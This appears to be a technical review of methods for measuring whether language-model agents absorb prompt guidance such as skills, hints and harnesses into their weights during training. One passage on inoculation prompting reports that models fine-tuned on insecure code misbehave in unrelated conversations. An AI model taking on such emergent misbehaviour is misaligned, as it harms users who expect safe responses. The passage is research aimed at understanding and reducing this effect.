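Text in a prompt can change a model's behaviour without containing anything useful. Guo and colleagues told two models that a predictor was right 25% of the time on four-option questions, which is no better than chance. A model that used this information correctly would ignore the prediction, but the log-odds of the predicted answer rose by 1.6 for Gemma and 2.7 for Qwen. A large gap at the start of training therefore doesn't prove that the guidance contains good advice.

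Training with random guidance keeps the length and format of the prompt but removes the useful content. If the gap for the real guidance narrows just as much in that run, the content did not cause the narrowing. The evaluator still has to check the NLL both with and without guidance, because an agent that sees useless advice on every task may learn to ignore that part of the prompt. Shi and colleagues also trained a group with random skills, but they gave it their best skills in the guided tests. Its guided results therefore mix the effect of training with the effect of unfamiliar text, and the researchers recommend relying on the comparisons without skills.

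#### Correct responses that ignore the guidance

An evaluator could also use the same checkpoints to score a second set of responses that solve the task in a way the guidance does not recommend, for example by finding a mug on the countertop before opening any cabinet. The original model can write these without guidance, and a filter can keep the successful ones that break the rule. General improvement should lower the unguided NLL of both sets, while absorption should lower it more for the responses that follow the rule.

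The two sets need similar unguided NLLs at the start. Otherwise, the set that was less probable has more room to improve and will seem to have gained more. Even with similar starting points, searching cabinets first may be the faster method, in which case reward will favour it regardless of the guidance. The evaluator can therefore learn more by repeating the comparison on the run trained without guidance.

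#### An arbitrary convention

A rule that doesn't affect reward can help show whether a model has absorbed its guidance, because training on reward alone would not teach the rule. For example, the guidance might tell an agent to open the higher-numbered of two cabinets when both are equally likely to contain the object. Half of the training runs use this rule and half use the opposite one. Suppose that, without guidance, the trained agents choose the higher number 70% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second (invented figures). The 30-point difference comes from the guidance, because any natural preference for high or low numbers affects both halves and cancels out. The unusual name that Lazaridis and colleagues taught their model worked in a similar way, since the model never gave that name without being told to.

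Failure to absorb a convention is weaker evidence than success. In GRPO, the advantages in a group sum to zero. If every attempt opens the higher-numbered cabinet first, the successful attempts raise the probability of that command and the failed ones lower it by about the same amount, so the rewards don't train the model to absorb the convention. The same is true of a useful rule that every attempt follows, but a useful rule that only some attempts follow will tend to appear more often among the successes. Testing with a convention could therefore underestimate how much useful guidance the model has absorbed.

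### Difference in differences

With a control run, the evaluator can subtract the narrowing that happens without guidance:

effect = [gap_with(start) − gap_with(end)] − [gap_without(start) − gap_without(end)]

Here "with" and "without" indicate whether the guidance was in the prompt during training. The evaluator measures each run's gap on the same scored responses. Economists and medical researchers call this calculation difference in differences. If both runs start from the same checkpoint, their starting gaps are equal and the formula reduces to gap_without(end) − gap_with(end).

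The figures in this table are invented.

| | Guided NLL | Unguided NLL | Gap | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of both runs | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| End, trained without guidance | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 1.36 |
| End, trained with guidance | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The gap falls by 0.40 nats in the run with guidance and by 0.28 in the run without it. The difference in differences is 0.12 nats, so 70% of the narrowing in the first run would have happened without the guidance. An evaluator who had only the first run would report that two thirds of the gap had disappeared, and might attribute all of that to the guidance.

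The last column gives the effect of the guidance on log-odds, treating each average NLL as if it came from a single token. In the control run this effect hardly changes, although the gap almost halves. In the guided run the effect falls by 0.15, or 11%. The two scales therefore give different estimates of how much the model has absorbed. Subtracting the control's gap removes the improvement that both runs share, but the guided run improved more than the control, and that extra improvement narrows its gap further. The log-odds column corrects for this if the constant-shift assumption holds.

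The method assumes that both runs would have narrowed the gap equally if neither had used guidance. Starting both from the same checkpoint, with the same tasks and settings, makes this reasonable on average. Two runs can still differ by chance, so the evaluator should repeat each with several random seeds and treat each run as one observation. Scoring thousands of tokens from only one run of each kind would precisely estimate the difference between those two runs but provide little evidence about the training method.

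Guo and colleagues use a related identity for one model. The final effect of a hint, measured in log-odds, equals its initial effect, plus the change during training in the answer given with the hint, minus the change in the answer given without it. They measured all three parts in a small network trained on 800 artificial questions. The second stage of training used only prompts with hints and rewarded the network for choosing the answer the hint suggested. Its answers to prompts without hints still changed substantially, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

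This drift also made two hint sources, one informative and one not, look more alike than they were. The network's final responses to them had a correlation of about 0.8 across questions, which fell to 0.32 after Guo and colleagues removed the drift in the unhinted answers. Part of what looked like a question's general susceptibility to hints came from how training had moved its unhinted answer. A likelihood gap for a single response could also reflect such drift, which is another reason to measure the gap in a control run.

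### Memorised tasks

An agent can also stop needing its guidance because it has memorized the task. Shi and colleagues trained on 16 games with eight attempts at each game per step, or about 400 attempts at each game over 50 steps. The 24 attempts they scored came from only two games. If those two were among the 16, as seems likely, the agent could have learned where the object was in each of them. "Go to drawer 3" would then become more probable without any skill in the prompt, and the gap would narrow even if the agent had learned nothing about how to search.

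#### Contamination tests with and without context

Researchers who look for leaked test questions in training data have developed measures that closely resemble the likelihood gap. *ReCaLL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes a text's log-likelihood first alone and then after a prefix of texts that the model has never seen, and divides the second value by the first. The prefix tends to reduce the likelihood of memorised texts more than that of other texts, and because log-likelihoods are negative, memorised texts receive higher scores.

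Xie and colleagues report results as AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one, so 50% is chance. On Wikipedia passages, ReCaLL reached about 90% and the next best method 75%, but the unseen passages were also more recent than the training ones. On a benchmark that draws both kinds of text from the same sources, ReCaLL averaged only 53% to 57%. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) adds that the original method took its prefixes from test-set texts known to be unseen, information a real investigator might not have.

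Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC) is even closer to the likelihood gap. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, score each text in a dataset alone and again after another text from the same dataset. The contamination score is the percentage of texts that become less probable with the added context. The added text usually helps when the dataset is unfamiliar, because it shows the format and vocabulary, but it adds little when the dataset is familiar and can disrupt memorized patterns.

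CoDeC measures the gap with added text in place of guidance and counts how often it is negative. Zawalski and colleagues take context that no longer helps as a sign of memorisation, whereas Shi and colleagues take it as a sign that the model has absorbed a skill. The numbers alone are not evidence for one reading over the other. A negative gap on frozen responses could also come from memorisation, if the guidance interrupts a sequence that the model would otherwise recall.

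CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, and its scores rose above 90% when Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned models on a dataset. However, fine-tuning on some questions from an exam benchmark also produced high CoDeC scores for the benchmark's unseen questions. The test detects familiarity with a kind of text, and an agent that had learned a general way of searching would be familiar with new games too.

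#### Later tests of the detectors

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, confirmed this weakness. They applied CoDeC and two other methods to 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. On four collections of text for which they knew what the models had been trained on, CoDeC gave high scores to both the training texts and the test texts left out of training. They recommend CoDeC for comparing models, not for proving that a model was trained on a particular set of questions.

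Tests on single texts do little better when the comparison is fair. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched training texts with unseen texts in wording and, where possible, in quality and date. The best of 15 methods that need no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.68. When the two groups no longer matched, the AUC of such methods changed by as much as 0.42, so a good result may reflect a difference between the texts rather than memory.

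Reinforcement learning makes contamination even harder to detect. Ordinary training raises the likelihood of fixed texts, and detectors look for signs of that increase. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that training on rewards removes these signs because it does not aim to make any fixed text more probable. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that GRPO on clean examples can hide contamination from an earlier stage. An agent that passes a contamination test after reward training may therefore still have memorised its games.

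#### Comparing trained and held-out games

Whoever runs the training knows which games the agent played, so they have a simpler option. Before training, they can collect guided responses to the training games and to other games of the same type, then track the gap on both sets. If the gap narrows only on the training games, the likely cause is memorisation. If it narrows equally on both sets, the agent has learned something general, but perhaps from reward alone, so this comparison also needs a training run without guidance.

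The held-out games should at first differ from the training games only in details such as room layout and object location. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks to track the state of a simple machine through as many as 25 steps, first writing out every state and then fewer and fewer. As the networks did more of the calculation internally, their accuracy fell on inputs sampled differently from the training inputs, possibly because they had learned shortcuts instead of the original procedure. A model can therefore internalise a procedure for familiar cases and still fail on unfamiliar ones, and testing only on very different games would miss what it had internalised.

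### New ability or easier access to an old one

Even if controls show that guidance caused the change, the model may not have gained a capability. On one view, training only made it use an existing ability without guidance in the prompt, since the original model produced the scored responses when it had that guidance. Lu and colleagues' agent did far better without skills after training than with them before training. On this view, only the part of that later performance that no prompt could have drawn from the original model counts as new.

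The opposing view is that an ability includes knowing when to use it. A person who can repair a pump only with the manual open is less capable than one who needs no manual. The original agent also depended on someone else to choose the right rule and put it in the prompt. For most practical purposes, an agent that opens the right cabinet without being given the rule is better at the task.

Tsilivis and colleagues give the second view some mathematical support. They study parity, a puzzle in which the network is given a string of bits and must determine whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. They prove that a simplified network can learn this by first writing out the intermediate results and then dropping them one at a time, until it gives the answer directly. Training on questions and answers alone could not have taught the network this in reasonable time,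 because learning parity that way is computationally hard. The steps were training examples, not advice in a prompt, but the result shows that temporary support can determine what a network is able to learn.

#### Does reward training add or only sharpen?

The same dispute exists about reinforcement learning. Its theoretical solution multiplies the probability of every successful response by exp(R/β). This only reweights responses the starting model could already have written, since a response with zero probability stays at zero. Taken literally, this means reward training can only strengthen abilities the model already has.

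But a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so the literal reading excludes very little. Suppose only one method works, and one response in a million uses it. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the ideal solution raises the probability of that method from 0.0001% to 99.8%. It would be odd to say that the model had the ability all along.

Real training can reinforce only what the model happens to try. In 100,000 attempts, a one-in-a-million method has about a 10% chance of appearing. If guidance makes it a one-in-a-hundred method, it will appear about 1,000 times. Guidance can therefore help the model learn a method that the same reward would probably never have produced without it, even if the reward alone fixes the method in the weights. The run without guidance would then fail almost completely, but the large difference between the two runs would not show whether the model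 had absorbed the wording of the advice or had only needed help to find the method.

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example, a system in which one model improves an agent by rewriting its scaffold (the prompt, tools and code around it) or by training its weights. On each of three tasks, the system first changed the scaffold until progress stalled and then trained the weights. On one task, cleaning up noisy counts of gene activity in single cells, changes to the scaffold raised the score from 0.048 to 0.241. The first trained checkpoint then added two operations that no earlier scaffold had proposed, setting negative values to zero and rounding the rest to whole numbers, and the score rose to 0.289.

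Hebbar and colleagues' search over scaffold changes did not find the knowledge that the model gained from weight training. They conclude that no scaffold change could supply it, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Clipping and rounding are ordinary programming operations, and the untrained model might well have produced the same two lines if its prompt had said "counts must be non-negative whole numbers". They also did not train the weights without first improving the scaffold, so the experiment cannot show whether the training depended on the earlier changes.

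The other gains are larger but have similar problems. Training cut the running time of a GPU program from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds, a reduction that is hard to attribute to one missing sentence in a prompt. It also raised accuracy at naming criminal charges from 50.0% to 70.1%, but the reward in that task came from running the agent's programs on the test cases themselves, so some of the gain may be specific to those cases.

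To test whether an ability is new, researchers could search for a prompt that makes the original model produce the behaviour, sampling many responses to each candidate. If they find one, the original model already had the ability and training made it easier to use. Each serious attempt that fails strengthens the case that the ability is new, but doesn't prove it, because an untried prompt might still work.

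## How the training method affects the transfer

Whether training should close the likelihood gap depends on which probabilities it changes directly. Researchers do one of three things with the guidance:

- **They leave it in the prompt throughout training.** Training then acts on guided probabilities, and any change in the unguided ones is a side effect of sharing the same weights.
- **They delete it from the training prompts**, either from recorded examples or gradually during reinforcement learning. The model then practises without it, as it will later have to work.
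- **They train the unguided model to match guided behaviour**, with a loss (the quantity that training minimises) designed for that purpose.

Fine-tuning on recorded examples with the guidance deleted is already a simple form of matching, because the loss it minimises is exactly the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the guided response without the guidance.

### Leaving the guidance in the prompt

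Fine-tuning on guided responses with the guidance in the prompt lowers guided NLL, so the gap widens unless unguided NLL falls by at least as much. For example, if training raises the probability of "open cabinet 2" from 0.36 to 0.72 with the rule and from 0.06 to 0.09 without it, some of the behaviour has transferred, but the gap has grown from 1.79 to 2.08 nats.

The side effect can be too small to detect. In one stage of *SIRI*, the agent practises both with and without skills in its prompt. After that stage, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 80.5% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, with its skills and 71.9% without them. An agent that had never had skills reached 72.8%. A final distillation stage raised unguided success to 81.3%, although it also gave the agent more training.

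*Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for agents that search the web. The guidance is a list of actions from a recorded solution, and a special objective lets the unguided model learn from guided attempts. The table gives the percentage of questions that a 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly without guidance.

| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench |
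|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only, no guidance | 25.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| Guidance, without the special objective | 22.3 | 21.8 | 21.0 |
| Guidance, with the special objective | 35.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 |

Guidance without the special objective helped on WebWalkerQA but not on GAIA, so some transfer can happen by itself, but not reliably.

### Prompts that keep a behaviour from spreading

Researchers can also use this weakness on purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in every prompt. When tested without that instruction, the new model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals.

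They also scored ten fixed responses under a neutral prompt while training a smaller model, which in effect tracks the likelihood without guidance. When the training prompts asked for Spanish, capitalised English responses soon became almost certain under the neutral prompt, while the probability of lower-case Spanish responses quickly levelled off. Although every training answer was in Spanish, the model's tendency to use Spanish still depended largely on the instruction.

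The effect of a training prompt depends on what it says. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to misbehave in unrelated conversations. A training prompt that described the flaw in the code reduced this misbehavior, but a similarly worded prompt that did not mention the flaw did not.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change in general. The arithmetic of fine-tuning supports this, because the push on a correct token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the instruction raises a Spanish word's probability from 0.01 to 0.95, the push drops from 0.99 to 0.05. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a consistent finding by Wichers and colleagues that prompts which bring out a trait more strongly also tend to inoculate better.

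Inoculation does not erase the behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), other prompts brought it back, especially those that put the network in a state similar to its state during training. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. A large remaining gap can therefore mean that the behaviour is in the weights but appears only after certain prompts.

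### Two experiments on removing skills

If guidance in the training prompt can limit how much a behaviour transfers, removing the guidance should increase the transfer. Two papers from November 2026 tested this, and their results seem to conflict.

In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained models on edited recordings of real agents that had loaded a written skill partway through a task. They deleted the request for the skill, its text and any remarks about using it, but kept the agent's later actions. They trained control models on the same recordings with nothing deleted. The tests began just before the point where the original agent had loaded its skill, and the models weren't given the skill's text. A judge model then scored up to three rounds of work from 1 to 5.

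| Model and training | Still asked for a skill | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 16.7% | – |
| 8B, skill text retained | 44.5% | +0.42 |
| 8B, skill text removed | 2.6% | +1.23 |
| 72B, before training | 33.6% | – |
| 72B, skill text retained | 59.5% | −0.37 |
| 72B, skill text removed | 0.9% | +0.45 |

The difference in quality is probably smaller than the last column suggests. The reported percentage gains imply that the judge gave the same answers from the untrained 8B model an average of 2.26 in one comparison and 2.56 in the other. The trained models' own scores were about half a point higher with removal than with retention, not 0.81.

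Chen and colleagues found the opposite. They trained students with 4 and 9 billion parameters on 512 responses that a larger teacher had written with skills in its system prompt. Two groups of students trained on the same responses, but only one group had the skills in its prompt during training. When tested without skills, that group scored 2.15 to 4.01 percentage points higher than the other in all six combinations of benchmark and model size.

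#### Do the results conflict?

The findings on skill requests do not conflict, because the two experiments put the skills in different places. In the recordings Liu, Ai and colleagues used, asking for a skill is one of the agent's actions. Training on the intact recordings teaches the model to ask, and the tests start at the same point where it learned to do so. A wasted request also uses up one of the three rounds, which may explain part of the lower quality. Chen and colleagues put their skills in the system prompt, which the student reads but does not learn to write.

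Removal also differed between the two experiments. Liu, Ai and colleagues edited their recordings so that nothing in them depended on the missing skill. Chen and colleagues deleted the skill from the prompt but left in the teacher's references to it, which may be why removal did worse.

The inoculation results suggest another possible reason. An instruction to speak Spanish already makes Spanish words very probable, which leaves little to learn. A small student with a skill in its prompt may still assign low probability to a much larger teacher's responses, so training can still change the student a lot. Comparing the students' guided NLL on the teacher's responses before training would test this.

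Both results are tentative. Liu, Ai and colleagues used one training seed and replayed recorded tool results instead of running the agent's commands. Chen and colleagues' difference of 2 to 4 points on any one benchmark could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals in a related comparison are 7 to 14 points wide. The agreement among all six differences is better evidence, because six independent comparisons would all point the same way only one time in 32 if retaining the skills made no difference. But the system that chose the training data had tried five rounds of skills and examples, always with the skills retained, and had access to the benchmark scores, so it may have settled on data that suit retention.

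#### Losing the habit of asking for help

Liu, Ai and colleagues also tested tasks that need a specific skill, such as a skill that describes a private interface. After training with the skill text removed, the 8B model requested a skill in only 13.2% of these tasks, down from 50.0%. Adding one intact recording for every four edited ones restored the rate to 52.6%, but the model then also requested general skills in 19.5% of the original tests. Its score on those tests was still 1.00 point above the untrained model's, so how often a model requests a skill is a poor measure of how well it works without one.

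The quality gain may not come from particular skills either. About 40% of the test cases involved skills absent from the final training data. The judge preferred the trained 8B model in 82.2% of those cases, almost the same as the 82.8% overall. The researchers see this as transfer to new skills, but a general improvement from imitating good agents would produce the same result.

### Training the unguided model to match

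Four methods train the unguided model directly on guided behaviour or on a guided model's probabilities. Their losses are closely related to the likelihood gap.

#### On-policy context distillation

Ye and colleagues let the student write a response y without the guidance c. A teacher then reads the same response with c in its prompt and gives its own probabilities at every position. The loss is the average over positions of

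KL( P_student(next token | x, earlier tokens) ‖ P_teacher(next token | x, c, earlier tokens) )

In practice, the training loss sums over only the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. If the teacher and student share the same weights, it is KL(U ‖ G) divided over the tokens. The average likelihood gap on unguided responses is −KL(U ‖ G), so the method trains that gap towards zero, apart from differences in how lengths are averaged. With a frozen teacher, the student moves towards the original guided model instead.

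The student can outperform the prompted model it is trained to match. On the box-pushing game Sokoban, a 4-billion-parameter model won 9.4% of games without written experience in its prompt and 48.4% with it. After distillation, the model won 53.9% without the experience in its prompt.

#### SIRI's loss on guided actions

The loss in *SIRI* scores the agent's guided actions with the skills removed:

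loss = −(1/Z) Σ w × log P(action token | x, earlier tokens)

Here Z is the number of tokens with a positive weight. The weight w is zero for reasoning, for actions with a negative advantage, and for tasks on which the skills did not raise the average reward. Otherwise it grows with the action's advantage. The loss is therefore a weighted version of the first term of the likelihood gap under action-only scoring, the unguided NLL of guided commands. The loss does not use the guided probabilities.

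#### The mixed objective

Ji and colleagues use guidance only when every unguided attempt at a task has failed, and then search for the shortest list of reference actions that leads to a success. For each token of a guided attempt, they compute

ratio = P_new(token | x, earlier tokens) / P_old(token | x, c, earlier tokens)

and multiply it by the attempt's advantage. Before the weights change, the new and old models are the same, so the ratio is exp(−gap) for that token. In a successful attempt, training raises the unguided probability until the ratio slightly exceeds one, where a limit stops the push. This closes the gap token by token.

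The ratio also scales the size of each update. If the guidance makes a token 100 times as probable, the update for that token is at first only a hundredth of its normal size, so the model is slowest to learn the tokens that depend most on the guidance. Using as little guidance as possible makes such extreme ratios rarer.

#### The gap as a training signal

Yu and colleagues go furthest and use the gap itself. The student acts without guidance, and each token it writes receives the signal

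log P_teacher(token | x, c, earlier tokens) − log P_student(token | x, earlier tokens)

A positive signal raises the token's unguided probability and a negative one lowers it. If the teacher and student had the same weights, the signal would equal the token's likelihood gap. Ignoring limits on update size, the average update over the student's own samples has the same direction as the update from Ye and colleagues' loss with the same teacher.

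The methods differ in which tokens they affect most. The table shows how strongly three of them would raise the unguided log-probability of each token in "open cabinet 2", using the earlier probabilities, an advantage or weight of one, and a teacher equal to the student.

| Token | Guided | Unguided | *SIRI* | Ji and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
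| cabinet | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last method concentrates on the word that the rule affects most. The other two also reinforce the cabinet number because it was part of a good attempt, even though the rule does not mention it.

### When the measure is also the target

After any of these methods, a smaller gap on the training responses shows little more than that the optimiser worked. If an evaluator applies SIRI's loss to a set of guided commands and then reports that their unguided NLL has fallen, the result nearly repeats the training curve. The model may have learned the advice, or only those commands in those rooms. The same fall is stronger evidence of absorption if the guidance was left in the prompt during training, because the loss never directly trained the model to lower unguided NLL, although general improvement could still explain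 the fall.

Held-out tasks and quantities that the loss did not use provide better evidence. After on-policy distillation, fresh guided responses are especially useful because the evaluator can use them to measure KL(G ‖ U), while the training minimised a divergence in the other direction. SIRI's loss covered only the commands, so after its training the evaluator could check whether the agent's unguided reasoning now leads to the recommended action.

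Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*, trained an image generator to need less prompt guidance. An agent rewrites a user's request into a better prompt, and the generator learns to produce from the original request alone what it would produce with the better prompt added. This training raised the average score on four benchmarks from 60.52 to 65.09. Training with prompts written for a different task raised it only to 61.05, so most of the gain depended on the right prompt rather than the extra training.

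### What may never transfer

Some guidance, such as retrieved cases or the details of a private interface, cannot move into fixed weights because its content changes. A scaffold that calls a model many times may also fail to transfer if a single run of the model cannot carry out the whole computation.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves this for finding a path through a network of one-way links. The model only has to answer whether there is a link from one point to another. A simple search program keeps a list of the points it has reached and asks the model about further links until it finds the target or runs out of links to check. For N points, the program asks at most N² questions.

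A student without the program has to decide from the full map whether a path exists. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer (the usual kind of language model) with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that shallow circuits can solve. This holds even if it first writes a chain of reasoning whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Path-finding is among the hardest problems in a class called NL, which most researchers believe is not contained in TC⁰. If they are right, no such student can solve every case, however long it trains.

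The theorem applies to maps of unlimited size and students that must never fail. It does not establish how many ordinary cases a given model can learn, and it does not cover longer reasoning. It also does not rule out absorbing a fixed rule. A model that reads a rule in its prompt is still a transformer with a fixed number of layers, so adding the rule does not take it outside that class.

Gai and colleagues ran experiments that fit the theory. They trained small networks, called students, to copy search programs on bracket puzzles and Sokoban. Students the same size as the model inside the program performed worse than the full system, even with more data, more training or different formats. Larger students matched the full system. Same-sized students also did so when the program was simpler, but only on familiar kinds of puzzle. On arithmetic problems with 20 steps, a model that had learned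 to write out 19 or 20 of the steps matched the scaffolded version, while models that wrote out only a few did far worse.

On competition maths, a scaffold that called a 1.7-billion-parameter model 85 times answered 43.6% of problems correctly. A student of the same size levelled off near 36%, while the original model scored about 31% in one attempt. Training more of the student's weights added little, but a 4-billion-parameter student matched the scaffold. Larger models are usually better at maths to begin with, so this result does not prove that the larger student absorbed the scaffold.

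The likelihood gap is hard to define for such scaffolds. The final answer comes from many model calls and a program's decisions, so no single guided prompt gives its probability. An evaluator can still compute the unguided NLL of the recorded work, but has no guided NLL to subtract from it.

#### Useful prompts and absorbable prompts

Even a fixed prompt that works well may be hard to absorb. The original image generator scored 81.83 with the full agent, so training captured only 21% of the agent's gain. Training could not have captured all of the gain, because it transferred only the prompts, and the agent also checks its images and tries again.

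Wang, Liu and colleagues then kept only the prompts that had produced a visibly better image than the original request did. The average score rose only from 65.09 to 65.14, and they conclude that a more useful prompt is not necessarily easier to absorb. But the filter also removed 40% of the training examples and changed the mix of tasks. A similar score from fewer examples could equally mean that the model learned more from each useful prompt. A fair test would compare sets of equal size and composition.

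Guidance that hurts a model when placed in its prompt can still help it through training. Ye and colleagues found that small models did worse with a larger model's written experience in their prompts, but improved when they learned from the larger model while it used that experience. In this case, the small model's own likelihood gap would be a poor measure of what it could absorb, because the guided model worth copying is the larger one.

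## Comparing the likelihood gap with what the model does unguided

An evaluator can also remove the guidance and observe how the model attempts real tasks, instead of scoring existing text. Researchers have built several measures this way, and any of them can disagree with the likelihood gap.

### Success with and without the guidance

*SKILLC* uses the behavioural counterpart of the likelihood gap. For each type of ALFWorld task,

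success gap = success rate with the skill − success rate without it

The training program measures this gap every 10 steps and smooths it:

smoothed gap = 0.7 × previous smoothed gap + 0.3 × new success gap

Once the smoothed gap falls below zero, the program permanently withdraws the skill. The success gap closed partway through training and then settled slightly below zero. Two of the six skills were still in use at step 100, and none were at step 150. The count at step 150 is weak evidence of absorption, because a preset limit also cut the number of permitted skills from six to three and then to none.

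Success rates are noisy. If the agent solves about 80% of its tasks and each measurement uses 25 tasks per condition, the success gap has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which smoothing eventually reduces to about 5. A skill that still helps by 5 points would look harmful at about one check in seven, and the program never restores a skill it has removed. On the simplest task type, moving one object, the *SKILLC* agent solved 88.5% of tasks, against 100% for the agent that Lu and colleagues trained. *SKILLC* attributes the lower rate to weak signals on tasks that the agent already does well.

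After training, Lu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter agent solved 86.3% of ALFWorld tasks with skills and 87.9% without them. On a test set of 140 games, that difference would be about two games, so the two results are best treated as equal. On WebShop, agents of both sizes bought the right product 2.3 percentage points more often without skills, a difference of three of the 128 tasks, but their average scores, which give partial credit, were slightly lower.

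The comparison can still detect an agent that depends on its skill files. When Lu and colleagues allowed all six files throughout training, success dropped by 13.3 points once they removed them. When they reduced the number of files on schedule but chose the remaining ones at random, success dropped from 76.6% to 62.9%.

A small success gap is harder to interpret because it can occur both before the agent has learned to use its skills and after it has stopped needing them. In the same experiments, the benefit from skills was low at first, rose as the agent learned to use them, and fell back towards zero as training withdrew them.

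In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined this ambiguity in public skill libraries, whose maintainers want to retire skills that a model no longer needs. They call a skill internalised if the model scores at least 0.7 out of 1 both with and without it, and uncovered if the model scores below 0.4 both ways. On their main set of tasks, retiring every skill with a success gap of zero or less would remove 45.4% of the internalised skills and 53.4% of the uncovered ones. They also prove that a measure cannot separate the two groups if it is always zero when the success rates with and without the skill are equal. More attempts at the same task do not fix this weakness, which the likelihood gap shares.

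Their alternative retires a skill when the unguided score is 0.8 or above. A high score may only mean that the task was easy, so they trust it only if the skill raises another model's score on that task by more than 0.1. Just 52.6% of the tasks with high unguided scores passed this check. When they tested the verdicts on a second task for the same skill, their rule had retired 14% of the uncovered skills, compared with 45% for a rule that retires skills with a success gap within 0.1 of zero. But a high unguided score does not show where the ability came from.

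### Measures of progress

An early score for the transfer comes from Choi, Jo and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Injection*. Their title refers to moving a prompt into the weights, not to the security attack that now has the same name. If X is a model's result on a task, then

score = max(0, X_trained − X_without) / (X_with − X_without)

X_trained is the trained model's result without the prompt. The other two terms are the results of untreated models, first without the prompt and then with it. A score of 0 means that training did not change the result, and a score of 1 means that the trained model matched the prompted one.

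On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, accuracy was 44.0% without the prompt, 63.6% with it and 63.3% after training, for a score of 0.985. On a test of logical inference, the prompt raised accuracy only from 64.2% to 67.9%, and one training method reached 68.2%, for a score of 1.08. When the prompt helps this little, a change of one percentage point in accuracy changes the score by 0.27, so noise can easily dominate. The score also can't go below zero, so it doesn't show how far training reduced accuracy below the level without the prompt.

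The score doesn't work for reinforcement learning. Before training, Lu and colleagues' agent reached 17.6% on ALFWorld without skills and 23.8% with them. After training, it reached 87.9%. Its score would be 11.3, which does not mean that it absorbed the skills eleven times over.

*SkillScaffold* measures improvement over time instead. For the training tasks on which skills had helped early,

recovery = later unguided success − early unguided success

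Recovery was 19.7 percentage points on WebShop, 29.6 on ALFWorld, 65.0 on ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and 16.6 on τ²-Bench (customer service conversations with tools). The 95% interval for WebShop runs from 0.0 to 39.5, while the other three exclude zero. Ordinary learning could account for much of this recovery, since the same base model solved 19.3% of familiar ScienceWorld tasks before training and 92.6% after GRPO without any skills.

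Choosing tasks on which guidance helped can also inflate the figure through regression to the mean. Suppose guidance has no effect and the agent solves every task half the time. An evaluator runs four guided and four unguided attempts at each task, and keeps the tasks on which the guided attempts did better. Unguided success on those tasks averages only 31%, because the selection favours tasks on which the unguided attempts happened to go badly. When the evaluator runs new unguided attempts, the success rate returns to 50%, a recovery of 19 points without any learning. The evaluator can avoid this bias by measuring early success with new attempts after choosing the tasks.

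### Looking for particular behaviours

In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for specific behaviours. Their harnesses gave a model tools, written advice and automatic checks for three kinds of work: editing spreadsheets, using simulated apps, and working out which chemicals would react to form a given molecule. During training, a stronger model consulted the harness's guidance and corrected the student model's proposed responses before they took effect. The student then learned to imitate the corrected runs.

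To see what had transferred, the researchers wrote small programs that search a run for a behaviour, such as reopening a spreadsheet after saving it. For each behaviour they kept the test tasks on which the untrained model showed it with the harness but not without, and dropped behaviours with fewer than 10 such tasks. Then

recovery rate = kept tasks on which the trained model shows the behaviour without the harness / all kept tasks

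The rate averaged 82.3% over 28 behaviours. It ranged from 40% for fetching every page of a list of results to 100% for several others.

The untrained model scores 0% by construction, which creates another selection problem. If it showed a behaviour at random in half its runs, a second run would seem to recover the behaviour on half of the kept tasks. That second run's score would be a fair baseline. Chance can't explain every result, though. For writing molecules in a standard form, 73 of the 100 test tasks qualified, so the untrained model had skipped this step on at least that many, and the trained model did it on all 73.

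Recovering behaviours is also different from recovering performance. On the chemistry tasks, recovery averaged 89%, but the trained model solved 30.0% of them without the harness, while the untrained model had solved 38.0% with it. On the app tasks, recovery averaged 58%, but the trained model completed 58.9% of scenarios without the harness, compared with 48.2% for the untrained model with it. Ye, Lu and colleagues point out that the chemistry harness also supplied knowledge and working tools. A model can learn to follow a checklist without gaining that knowledge.

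The harness's guidance mattered. When the stronger model corrected the student without that guidance, the student solved only 11% of the chemistry tasks, about the same as before training.

### Why likelihood and behaviour can differ

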